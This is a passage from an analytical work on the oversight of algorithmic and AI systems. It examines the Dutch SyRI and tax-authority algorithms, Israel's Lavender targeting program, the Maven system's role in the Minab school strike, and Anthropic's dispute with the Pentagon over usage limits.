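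Civil rights groups, a trade union federation and two writers sued the state over SyRI. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague struck down the SyRI legislation because it violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud. But the government would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people could then adjust their behaviour to avoid detection. The judges could not check the government's assurance that SyRI was not self-learning, or determine whether it discriminated. People whom SyRI had not flagged as a risk could not find out that it had processed their data.

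In *Johnson v. Weinberger*, secrecy about launch on warning had left the plaintiff unable to prove his case. In The Hague, secrecy counted against the state, because the Convention requires a government to justify an interference with private life. A court can therefore restrict a system it does not understand if the law requires the government to explain it. The Dutch government did not appeal, but the judgment came six years after the law took effect.

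### The register, the supervisor and the auditors

The government opened a national algorithm register in December 2022, in which agencies describe the systems they use. When the Netherlands Court of Audit surveyed central government in October 2024, agencies reported 433 AI systems, of which only 5 per cent were in the register. A citizen therefore could not rely on it to find out which systems the state was using. This does not prove that agencies were hiding anything, because some of the systems were only experiments and no general law required agencies to register them. Agencies had also not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems.

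A complete register would have some value, because an entry stating that the childcare model scored people on nationality could have given Omtzigt or a parent's lawyer something to challenge years earlier. But agencies write the entries themselves, and in 2017 the tax authority gave even its regulator a wrong answer. Audits are a stronger check because the auditor can demand the underlying files. In 2022 the Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms and found that six did not meet its basic requirements.

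Since 2023 a unit of the data protection regulator has coordinated the supervision of algorithms. Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024) quotes the regulator as saying that "very little has changed" since the parliamentary findings on the scandal. The 2024 inquiry recommended raising the regulator's budget to at least €100 million a year. It also recommended that agencies explain why they select people for checks, and that they keep selecting some people without a risk model so that they have a sample for testing the model's selections.

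Investigations in 2025 again found problems at the tax authority. In March the government published the accountancy firm KPMG's study of the Risk Analysis Model (RAM), a large database on citizens and businesses, and concluded that using RAM had broken the privacy and security rules of the time. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Onderzoek naar RAM en de ‘met RAM vergelijkbare systemen’* (2025) followed in July. The Dutch Ministry of Finance (2025) told parliament that this investigation also covered six similar systems.

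Another of the regulator's investigations found no proper justification for half of the algorithms the tax authority uses for tasks such as checking returns. *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service*, published in October by the campaign group Bits of Freedom (2025), treats these algorithms as unlawful. The tax authority considered that an exaggeration, because the regulator had only questioned whether they complied with the law. Even if the tax authority is right, it could not justify many of its selection rules more than four years after a government had resigned over the scandal. Amnesty International (2026) still includes Dutch social fraud detection among its examples of harmful risk profiling by governments.

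RAM also exposes a gap in the register. Officials could use RAM to run analyses that nobody had defined in advance, on data that included first and second nationalities. A register entry describing the database would not show that someone had used it to look up every Ghanaian.

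## Israel's AI target lists in Gaza

In the Gaza war, the Israeli army used a program called Lavender that marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer who reviewed the people it marked recalled spending 20 seconds on each. A second program, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), proposed buildings to attack. The army says that both programs only help analysts sort intelligence and that a person verifies every target.

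Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call, quoted them anonymously and reported that all six had served in the war and worked with AI targeting. Four of the six gave the figure of 37,000, according to The Guardian's *'The machine did it coldly'* (2024). The 20-second figure comes from one senior officer, "B.", who was describing his own routine.

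### How the programs picked targets

Lavender gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Human Rights Watch (2024) believes that Lavender, or a tool built on the same technology, uses positive-unlabelled learning. With this method, developers supply data on people the army already suspects and on a much larger population whose status is unknown, but none on confirmed civilians. The program identifies features the suspects share and searches for them in everyone else.

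Outsiders do not know exactly which features Lavender used. Yossi Sariel, commander of the signals intelligence unit that developed it (Unit 8200), described a very similar "target machine" in a 2021 book. That machine would raise the score of someone who shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant or who often changed phones or addresses. If Lavender relied on such signs, they became less useful after 13 October 2023, when the army ordered more than a million people in northern Gaza to leave their homes. One of Abraham's sources complained that the training data counted civil defence workers as Hamas operatives, which would have made the program more likely to flag people who communicated like civilians.

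Less is known about the Gospel. It processes surveillance data to list structures as targets. Media reports say these include tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants and "power targets", which are civilian buildings that the army attacks to shock the population into putting pressure on Hamas. An earlier +972 report, which The Conversation summarises, said the Gospel generates targets "almost automatically".

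A person's score makes them a target only if it reaches a threshold that someone has set. In a 2023 lecture, the head of Unit 8200's data science centre said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". B. told Abraham that officers attacked at a lower threshold on days when they ran out of targets. He also said that when they defined a Hamas operative more broadly, Lavender began to flag police officers and civil defence staff.

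Lowering the threshold also makes the list's overall error rate misleading. Suppose the 25,000 highest-scoring people on a list include 1,000 who are not militants, and officers then lower the threshold to add 12,000 more, of whom 2,700 are not militants. The error rate for the whole list rises from 4 per cent to 10 per cent, but among the added names it is 22.5 per cent.

### From a score to a strike

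Abraham's sources said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and judged that Lavender had correctly identified 90 per cent of them. The army then let officers adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. For suspected junior militants, the only remaining check on identity was whether the target was a man, which an officer could usually tell from a voice. "I had zero added value as a human", B. said. He thought most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant gave his phone to a son, a brother or another man, and this check could not catch those mistakes.

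Tracking software, including a program called Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a man marked as a target entered his family's home. Other software estimated how many civilians were inside. It took the number of residents before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly left, so a house of ten in a neighbourhood thought to be half empty counted as five people.

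Officers compared the estimate with a fixed limit on civilian deaths for each junior militant. B. remembered a limit of 15 in the first week, which fell to five and later rose again, and another officer remembered 20. When the limit was five, the house of ten could pass even if all ten people were still inside. The bomb sometimes fell hours later. One officer described a strike at three in the morning on a man who had been home at eight the previous evening. By then he had moved his family elsewhere, but two other families were in the building. The sources also said that for junior targets the army had stopped doing its usual check of who had been killed.

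The official procedure has many more steps. The Israeli army (IDF, 2024) states that a trained analyst must independently examine the basis for each suggested target and that an authorised intelligence officer must approve it. An operational commander then considers legal and humanitarian advice, weighs the expected harm to civilians from that strike, and decides whether to attack.

### What is agreed and what is disputed

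Both sides accept that the programs exist, that they combine large amounts of intelligence, and that people approve the strikes. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) notes that the army does not appear to deny using technology to produce targets on a large scale. The two sides disagree mainly about what the approval involves.

| Question | Abraham's sources | The army |
|---|---|---|
| What does Lavender do? | Scores people as likely militants | Cross-references existing intelligence |
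| Who identifies a junior target? | Lavender, after which an officer checks that he is male | An analyst, after an independent examination |
| How do officers judge harm to civilians? | By a fixed allowance per target | By a separate assessment of each strike |
| Was there a list of 37,000 people to attack? | Yes, at its peak | No |

The army's position is weakest on the first question. In The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the army calls Lavender "simply a database" and denies using any AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. Yet in the 2023 lecture, a serving officer described a tool "for finding new terrorists", first used in Gaza in 2021, that rated people by their likeness to known militants. The denial could be accurate if the army had abandoned that tool or if Lavender is a different one, but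 the lecture is evidence that does not depend on anonymous witnesses.

The accounts of verification are easier to reconcile, because the army describes what its rules require and the officers describe what they did. Written rules are poor evidence that tired people followed them in October 2023. But six officers can't establish what happened across a whole army, and they disagree about dates. One, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, which would mean it ended at about the time the army approved the unchecked use of Lavender. Another said the tracking list grew to tens of thousands a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza.

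The 90 per cent figure is uncertain too. Abraham describes it as accuracy in identifying an "affiliation with Hamas", which also governed Gaza, so some of the correct results may have been people who never fought. If the rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 were wrong and 33,300 were right. The second number is higher than American and Israeli pre-war estimates of Hamas's military wing, which ranged from 25,000 to 30,000. Members of Islamic Jihad may account for the difference, or the army may have broadened its definition of a militant.

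### Time for a proper review

Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, so ten officers on eight-hour shifts would finish in less than three days. At 30 minutes each, the review would take 18,500 hours, and the same ten officers would need 231 days. The extra work would be modest for an army, since about 77 officers on the same shifts could give every name half an hour within a month.

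The army could also have reviewed only the targets it was about to attack. It announced that it had struck 15,000 targets of all kinds in the first 35 days. Spending half an hour on each would have taken 7,500 hours, which 27 officers could have worked in that time. Spending a full working day on each would have taken about 430 officers, and Israel had called up roughly 300,000 reservists. Trained analysts are much scarcer than reservists, and some targets move before anyone can spend a day on them, but the number of names does not explain why a review should take 20 seconds.

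### Volume and command

In earlier wars, the army attacked people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and officers spent a long time on each case. After 7 October, when Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in Israel and abducted about 240, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target regardless of rank. People made this strategic decision, but Lavender made it practical by identifying suspected junior members, whom Israeli intelligence had not routinely tracked before the war.

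Commanders then wanted a constant supply of targets, and B. remembered them shouting, "Bring us more targets". Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza*, cites a newspaper account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, reported that the air force had hit 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not hit 5,000. Halevi answered that the army did not have that many approved targets. Netanyahu replied, "I don't care about targets", and told him to bring down buildings.

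If the account is accurate, the demand for volume came before the army's blanket approval of Lavender. Halevi's answer also suggests that the slow work of approving targets had limited the bombing, though it wasn't designed to. The air force had been hitting 750 targets a day, more than its average over the first 35 days, presumably from lists that officers had prepared before the war. It needed new names to keep going, and software could supply them faster than analysts could. Automation therefore removed this limit on the bombing, but political and military leaders were already pressing for more.

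Some officers defended the shortcut. One argued that verifying a junior militant during a war was not worth an analyst's time. B. trusted "a statistical mechanism" more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is close to Arkin's argument that machines may behave better than frightened or vengeful people. But Lavender only picked names, while people decided how many civilian deaths to allow, and another officer thought the policy so permissive that it contained "an element of revenge".

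That allowance probably mattered more to civilians than the 20 seconds did. If a real militant is at home with ten relatives, the strike kills the relatives whether an analyst took seconds or a day to confirm who he was. The officers partly agreed with the army that Hamas endangered civilians by operating among them, but said the army routinely chose to strike junior suspects in homes where no military activity was taking place, because the men were easier to find there. For comparison, Peter Gersten, an American general in the war against Islamic State, said the number of civilian deaths permitted in a strike on a low-level commander was typically zero. He needed special permission from the head of US Central Command for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians.

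More time for review would still have saved some people. With half an hour, an officer might have noticed that a phone had changed hands or that a man marked as a target worked for the civil defence, and a final check of the house would have shown whether he was still inside. The system also produced so many targets that one officer felt calling off a strike made no difference. "Because of the system, the targets never end", he said. Another officer added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the pace of attacks had slowed. He later called it a serious decision that senior officers had not made.

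### *NAZA* and the army's reply

Abraham and Rachel Szor returned to the subject in *NAZA*, a documentary that opened at the Venice Film Festival in September 2026. The title is the army's Hebrew acronym for expected civilian deaths. Abraham and Szor (2026) say in *‘NAZA’* that they interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. They had already published some of this testimony as news reports, so the film is not fully independent of the earlier investigation.

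Balmer (2026) reports in *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* that the officers in the film describe a system that drew on thousands of hacked phones. The words "daddy's home", picked up from a child's phone, could be enough to trigger a strike. Abraham said the expected civilian toll was sometimes as high as 500.

The IDF rejected the film's allegations the next day. It objected that nobody could verify who the witnesses were or whether they had served. In a longer reply three weeks later, it denied approving strikes that risked 500 civilian deaths, letting AI select targets or ignoring the results of strikes, according to Ben Kimon (2026), in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*. The Guardian, which produced the film, answered that the investigation also rested on classified documents and more than 100 sources, the Israeli daily Maariv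 reports. Documents showing how long officers spent on targets, or how many they rejected, could settle much of the dispute.

Abraham and Szor conclude that the army killed civilians intentionally, as a matter of policy. If they are right, Gaza is a poor example of humans losing control of machines, because the leaders got the bombardment they wanted. But officers further down the chain of command did lose control, because their approval of a strike no longer depended on who the target was. This procedure fails the tracking condition even though a person approves every strike.

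### Who could examine the systems

Military lawyers had the best access. The Guardian's sources said that in earlier operations a legal adviser signed off on the decision to treat an individual as a target. In this war, one officer said, the army's international law department gave "sweeping approval" to the allowance for civilian deaths. The lawyers thus went from reviewing individual cases to approving a rule in advance, although proportionality depends on the facts of each attack. The army denies that it judges strikes by category.

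Israel's Supreme Court had set a stricter standard in a 2006 ruling on targeted killings. It required the army to have well-founded information about a person before attacking them, and an independent investigation afterwards into whether the army had identified them correctly. The judges were considering individual operations, and the government could argue that a full-scale war against an armed group is different. But if the army stopped checking whom its strikes on junior targets had killed, nobody could properly investigate those strikes.

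The Foreign Affairs and Defense Committee of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, oversees the army mostly behind closed doors, so the public cannot judge how closely its members have questioned officers about Lavender. The army's published account, updated in October 2026, describes the rules at length but gives no review times, rejection rates or error rates.

Outside bodies have had only limited evidence about these programs. The lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak published a legal analysis of Lavender in June 2026. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview about the analysis, they argue that using such software leads to systematic violations of the law of war, but they too rely on journalists for the facts about Lavender's data. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army uses a tool that works like Where's Daddy? but could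 not establish when or where officers used any of these programs, or what other intelligence they consulted.

Human Rights Watch got its best look at the army's data by accident in May 2024, when its researchers found what appeared to be operational data in the source code of the army's public evacuation website. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks and gave population figures for each that matched a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch could not confirm what the army used the figures for. If officers used them to estimate how many people were in a house, they based those estimates on the population a decade earlier.

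## The Maven system and the school strike in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed a primary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. A preliminary American inquiry found the United States responsible. The US military was planning its strikes with the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that gathers intelligence, proposes and ranks targets, and matches weapons to them.

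Lavender gave the Israeli army the names of new people to attack, whereas the site in Minab had been listed in American files as a military base for years. The school had been part of that base until a fence separated them. The dispute is about why nobody corrected the files and whether people checked less carefully because they had Maven.

### From drone footage to target lists

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to sort drone footage from the Middle East. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes its original task as spotting possible militant hideouts with computer vision, software that recognises objects in images. In 2024, the technology chief of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said Maven had helped find targets for air strikes in Iraq. Airwars calls this the US military's first such public statement about individual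 strikes.

Palantir turned Maven from a tool for reading images into one for planning attacks. It now combines satellite and drone images, radar signals and intercepted communications on one screen. When an officer picks a target, the software works out which unit is best placed to hit it, from what direction and with what munitions. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that commanders used to need eight or nine systems for this. According to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Maven can also suggest and rank targets, and it cuts planning time from hours or days to minutes.

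In late 2024 Maven gained a language model, Anthropic's Claude. Accounts differ on what it did. Klare writes that commanders could ask the combined system for a list of, say, radar stations or senior officers, ranked by strategic importance. After a strike, the system could read the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Albergotti writes that Claude itself only scanned documents and summarised them for Maven. Both accounts may be right, since a summary of what a building is for can affect where it ranks. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic from military work and recruited other companies, including OpenAI.

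Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist who wrote a book about Maven, told GZERO Media (2026) that more than 179 data feeds enter the system. By her account, language models raised the number of targets it can process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000, and officers are gradually losing the ability to cross-check them. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, complained when introducing an interview with Manson that the debate lacked basic facts about what such systems do. "The government won't tell you", he said. The public has to rely on a journalist's book, officials' speeches and a supplier's conference to learn how its armed forces find targets. This is evidence that knowledge is becoming concentrated among a few people, although secrecy explains this better than the program's size does.

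### A thousand targets in a day

O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, writes that the campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. By the White House's count, American forces had hit more than 13,000 targets after 38 days, an average of about 342 a day.

If Manson's figures are right, the average day used about 7 per cent of Maven's capacity, and even the version without a language model could have handled the load. The comparison is rough because "processing" a target may mean much less than preparing a strike on it, and officers discard many candidates. But it suggests that software no longer limited the bombing much, and that the main limits were the supply of munitions and the time people needed for checking.

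Intelligence about buildings goes out of date, and checking it takes time. If an analyst needs four hours to update one file with recent satellite images and public records, a thousand files take 4,000 hours. A hundred analysts on twelve-hour shifts would need a little over three days. With only one day, they would update 300 files and leave the other 700 unchecked. The United States also had years of peace in which to update its files on Iran, so a short deadline removes only the last opportunity to do so.

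Political leaders wanted strikes at this pace. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at Carnegie, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Maven can identify the next radar for a commander to hit, but it can't determine whether hitting 13,000 targets will end the war. Nine months later, Iran was still fighting.

### How the school stayed on the list

Satellite images from 2013 show the school and an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base in the same compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to a CNN investigation that Common Dreams summarises. Images from 2018 show brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

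Officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review told Bloomberg that one American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database, as summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). The Defense Intelligence Agency therefore still labelled the school building a military target when it passed the data to Central Command, according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*. Central Command officers used the data to produce target coordinates.

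The agency kept its target files in two databases, an older one called MIDB and its intended replacement, MARS. Information about Iranian targets in both was marked as needing an update before use, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua's account of a CNN report. Three people told CNN that Pentagon leaders pressed junior officers for targets just before the war and for weeks after it began. Analysts gave priority to targets that could soon hit American forces, such as missile launchers and aircraft. Less threatening targets had to wait, and the information on some of them was ten years old. Two of the sources said senior commanders approved the strikes despite the warnings, out of "expediency".

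In the last day or two before a strike, reviewers normally look at each target again. If they notice something odd, they can request a software comparison of old and new satellite images. But a reviewer who sees only an outdated file has little reason to request one. It is unclear whether anyone did so before the Minab strike. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, according to Bloomberg, but it did not.

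Civilian protection specialists might have caught the mistake, because their job included mapping where civilians were. In 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked commanders whether to cut this staff by 65 per cent, keep a small office in Washington or abolish the programme. Defense One (2026) reports that nine commanders chose the 65 per cent cut, two refused all three options, and Central Command's leaders pressed to keep their whole team. That team shrank from ten people to one. The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress had required by law, shrank from 40 people to nine, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026).

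Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed at a Senate hearing that its civilian protection staff had been cut from ten to one. He said that the other nine had moved to other jobs and that dozens if not hundreds of people now shared the work, according to a transcript from Senator Mark Kelly's office, *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Demands Answers on Cuts to Civilian Protection Staff*. The command reportedly brought some specialists back for the war, but Bloomberg reported that none of them reviewed the Minab site. A full team might also have failed, since one defence official told The Intercept that Hegseth's subordinates would have sidelined it.

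### The strike and the count of the dead

When the war began that morning, the school announced it was closing, and teachers phoned parents to ask them to collect their children. Many parents said they had half an hour or less. A surviving teacher said the first missile struck at around 11.16 and the next less than a minute later. Airwars (2026) records at least two missiles, while Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* counts three.

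Iranian state media at first reported 168 children and 14 teachers dead, according to KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. In April, the Minab prosecutor lowered the official total from 168 to 156, made up of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and an unborn child. Airwars has identified at least 157 dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or under. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations mission also counted 157 dead and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. American senators cited 175 deaths in an April letter. The later counts are more reliable because investigators matched them to names. The prosecutor described 168 as the earlier total for everyone killed, so the first reports may have mistaken it for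 the number of children.

### Four explanations

Many critics immediately blamed AI, partly because newspapers were reporting that AI tools helped "pick targets", as Defense One noted in March. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was probably not the cause and spoke of "human error in wartime". Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, agreed. They said that people had deliberately targeted the base, choosing it in advance from a list built up over decades. The military used AI mostly for unknown or moving targets. Albergotti added that AI was unlikely to make this mistake, since an internet search would have turned up the school.

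Six months later, Bloomberg's sources named over-reliance on AI, old intelligence and the staff cuts as causes. Bloomberg also reported, according to EconoTimes, that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. CNN's sources put more of the blame on the commanders who ignored the warnings.

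| Explanation | What the records should show if it is right | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts failed to update the file | Planners without Maven would have received the same wrong entry | The entry was years out of date |
| Staff relied too much on AI | Reviewers seldom opened recent images, and errors became more common as the pace rose | Some staff expected Maven to flag bad data |
| The data was wrong and the software worked | Maven displayed the entry just as the database held it | Palantir denies fault, but later added checks |
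| Commanders ignored warnings | An officer approved a target whose file was overdue for review | Anonymous sources describe such approvals |

These explanations are compatible. The first is the best supported, and it doesn't depend on AI having been involved. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because intelligence officers had mistaken it for a Yugoslav supply office, and their databases still listed the embassy at its old address.

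Minab is an odd example of automation bias because, if CNN's sources are right, the databases themselves contained warnings and people overrode them. The commanders' decision is slightly easier to understand if hundreds of files carried the same warning, since they could not have used it to identify the one that contained a school. But the warning would still have been a reason to check the files before attacking.

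Over-reliance could explain why the people below those commanders did not check more carefully. Central Command staff expected Maven to find stale entries, while Palantir says that was not its responsibility, so each could assume that the other was doing it. This fails Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, which requires somebody involved to understand what the system can do. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision on the strike. He may well be right, but a person can make that decision while wrongly assuming that software has already checked the file.

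Maven's speed may have mattered more than its advice. The school was already sending children home, so a strike a day later would probably have hit an empty building. If planners could have prepared only 300 targets for the first day, they would presumably have started with missile launchers and air defences and left a minor base in Minab for later. On this argument, the scale of the campaign contributed to the deaths, even though the mistake was an old one. The argument is weaker if planners could have reached the same pace without Maven. The United States opened its 1991 and 2003 wars against Iraq with very large air attacks and no comparable software, but it had months to plan them. Bloomberg reported that in 2026 the order for an extensive assault came in the last days of February.

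The public still does not know whether Maven proposed the site or only displayed it, whether anyone opened a recent image, how long the review took, or who approved the target. Maven's logs might contain much of this information. It would also help to know how many of the other low-priority targets were wrong. If Minab was the only bad entry among a thousand, it looks like an isolated lapse by analysts. If one in fifty was wrong, about 20 such entries got through on the first day, and the command's process for checking targets had failed more generally.

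### The findings Congress has not seen

American officials knew early on that the United States was probably responsible. Within a week, the first two stages of a standard damage assessment pointed to an American strike, according to Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. ProPublica reports that President Donald Trump nonetheless blamed Iran on 7 March. He then suggested that Iran might have fired its own Tomahawk missiles, but Iran has none, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes.

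In the third stage of the assessment, the Defense Intelligence Agency would normally study all the relevant images and intelligence. By early July, nobody had ordered it to. One of Cohen's sources said the Pentagon was "in damage control" and remembered what happened a year earlier, when the agency contradicted Trump's claim to have "obliterated" Iran's nuclear sites. The agency's director later lost his job. A US official gave Cohen a different reason, that an independent investigation had replaced the third stage.

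An officer from outside Central Command ran that investigation and submitted a report in April. Central Command kept it and let only a few officers see what the people involved in the strike had said in interviews. The official explained that the failures went back years and needed further examination. Meanwhile, commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran could not learn from those interviews.

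Members of Congress wrote repeatedly to ask what had happened. More than 120 Democrats sent a letter to Hegseth in March. In April, a group of senators asked whether anyone had used AI "to identify, prioritize, or recommend this target", and whether Congress and the public would see the findings. Their letter set a deadline of 4 May (Office of Senator Luján, 2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings again on 13 July, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). Some two dozen Democratic senators wrote that there was "no justification for withholding an unclassified accounting of what happened". Asked that month whether he would release the findings, Trump said, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report". The findings were still unpublished in late October.

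Other parts of the oversight system worked better. The DoW Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, reported in May that the department had not fully carried out its own plan to protect civilians. Crow and Warren (2026) used that report in July to argue that the department no longer had the staff to obey the law. The report gave Congress evidence about the staff cuts, but the inspector general had examined the plan, not the strike.

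Disclosure is possible even when weapons are secret. Senators Hart and Goldwater published a detailed account of the false nuclear alarm of June 1980, including how officers had responded, before the end of that year. The Democrats who wanted the Minab findings had less power because Republicans controlled both houses. A minority can write letters but usually needs the majority's help to issue a subpoena.

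Trump also began the war without authorisation from Congress, which he could have done without any AI. According to O'Connor, both Trump and Vice President JD Vance acknowledged that the conflict had probably contributed to Republican defeats in the midterm elections on 3 November, eight months after the war began. Voters could judge the war by its cost and results, but they had no official account of how the military chose its targets.

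### Software that checks the intelligence

Central Command has tightened its rules for updating information on planned targets before a strike. It has also made dozens of changes to the software with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, which draws on Bloomberg, reports that Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The military also uses more public information. Some targeting specialists want automatic comparisons with services such as Google Maps, according to The Decoder.

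These changes can strengthen human control by directing people's attention to the doubtful cases. Suppose 20 of 1,000 targets are wrong, and the software flags 18 of them along with 98 correct ones. At an hour per target, 15 officers could examine the 116 flagged targets in one eight-hour shift, whereas examining all 1,000 would take 125 officers. If the officers recognise every real error among the flagged targets, two wrong targets remain, but a rushed review of the whole list might well miss more.

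The check works best with a separate source. In 1979, officers recognised a false missile warning because satellite and radar data did not match the computer display. A public map could likewise reveal an error in an intelligence file, and in Minab it probably would have. But a comparison limited to images and records already in the file can repeat the file's mistake.

The danger is that staff will miss bad targets among the 884 that the software does not flag. Before the strike, some staff already trusted Maven to do a check that it was not doing. Now that it does one, they have more reason to rely on it instead of looking for themselves. Jack Shanahan, the founding director of Project Maven, warned Albergotti about "short-circuiting critical human review". How serious this is depends on how many bad targets the software misses. Air Force Times cites Pentagon figures from 2024 in which Maven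 identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in bad conditions, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Those figures are old and concern a different task, but the Pentagon should publish the same kind of comparison for the new check.

Maven still cannot correct the military's main intelligence databases. This keeps a person in charge of the official record, so a faulty model cannot reclassify a hospital as a barracks without anyone noticing. But someone has to act on each warning. If nobody does, the wrong entry stays in the database for the next planner, as it did after the analyst's note in 2019.

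Commanders could have ignored a third warning along with the first two. A stronger safeguard would stop the software from sending a weapons crew a target whose file was overdue for an update until a named officer had updated it or written down why the strike could not wait. The officer could still go ahead in an emergency, but investigators would know whom to ask. Pentagon officials say, much as they did before Minab, that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself and that human commanders decide on strikes.

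AI is also taking over some of the work of the civilian-protection staff. In an Army exercise, an assistant developed by the Civilian Protection Center cut the time needed for a civilian assessment by 97 per cent, so that ten hours' work would take 18 minutes. At that rate, nine people with the assistant could produce more than seven times as many assessments as 40 people without it. The Intercept gives no figure for the accuracy of these assessments. Commanders gain control if they use the time saved to examine each target more closely, but if they use it to add targets, the review of each target stays as short as before.

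The military has to count its mistakes to find out whether any of this works. Cooper said in May that he had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals, and that he knew of one active investigation after the use of 13,629 munitions. Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents of civilian harm in Iran. The Pentagon was building a database to track such reports, due to start operating on 1 October 2025, but cancelled it. The military therefore has no reliable count of the civilian buildings that Maven misses, although it can count the targets that Maven now flags.

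## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the US military use its language model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon, which wanted to use Claude for anything the law allowed, responded by declaring the company a national security risk. After the strike on the school in Minab, members of Congress could not find out how the military had used its software. The dispute with Anthropic, which came to a head the day before that strike, was about who may limit such use in advance.

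Anthropic's lawsuit put contract terms, emails and internal memos on the public record. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

### The contract and the ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after an 18-month review, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users were looser than the commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically or see how the military used the model, so it relied on its customer to respect them.

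In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept those two. From December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft wording by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include the phrase "any lawful use".

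Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from federal agencies and military contractors. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The threats were inconsistent, since they treated Claude as both a danger to the armed forces and essential to them.

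Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Donald Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, though the Pentagon would keep using Claude for up to six months. The following day the United States attacked Iran with the help of Maven, which had Claude built into it.

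OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon as the break became public. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called the safety layer in that deal "safety theater", but he runs a competitor, so his opinion is weak evidence of what OpenAI had agreed to. Anthropic's refusal could keep only Claude out of autonomous weapons, whatever the terms of OpenAI's deal.

Several civilian agencies blocked Claude within days, while the Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days to stop using it. Language models seem easier to replace than the custom-built systems that worried Weizenbaum, because a rival usually sells a similar model.

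### Who should set the limits

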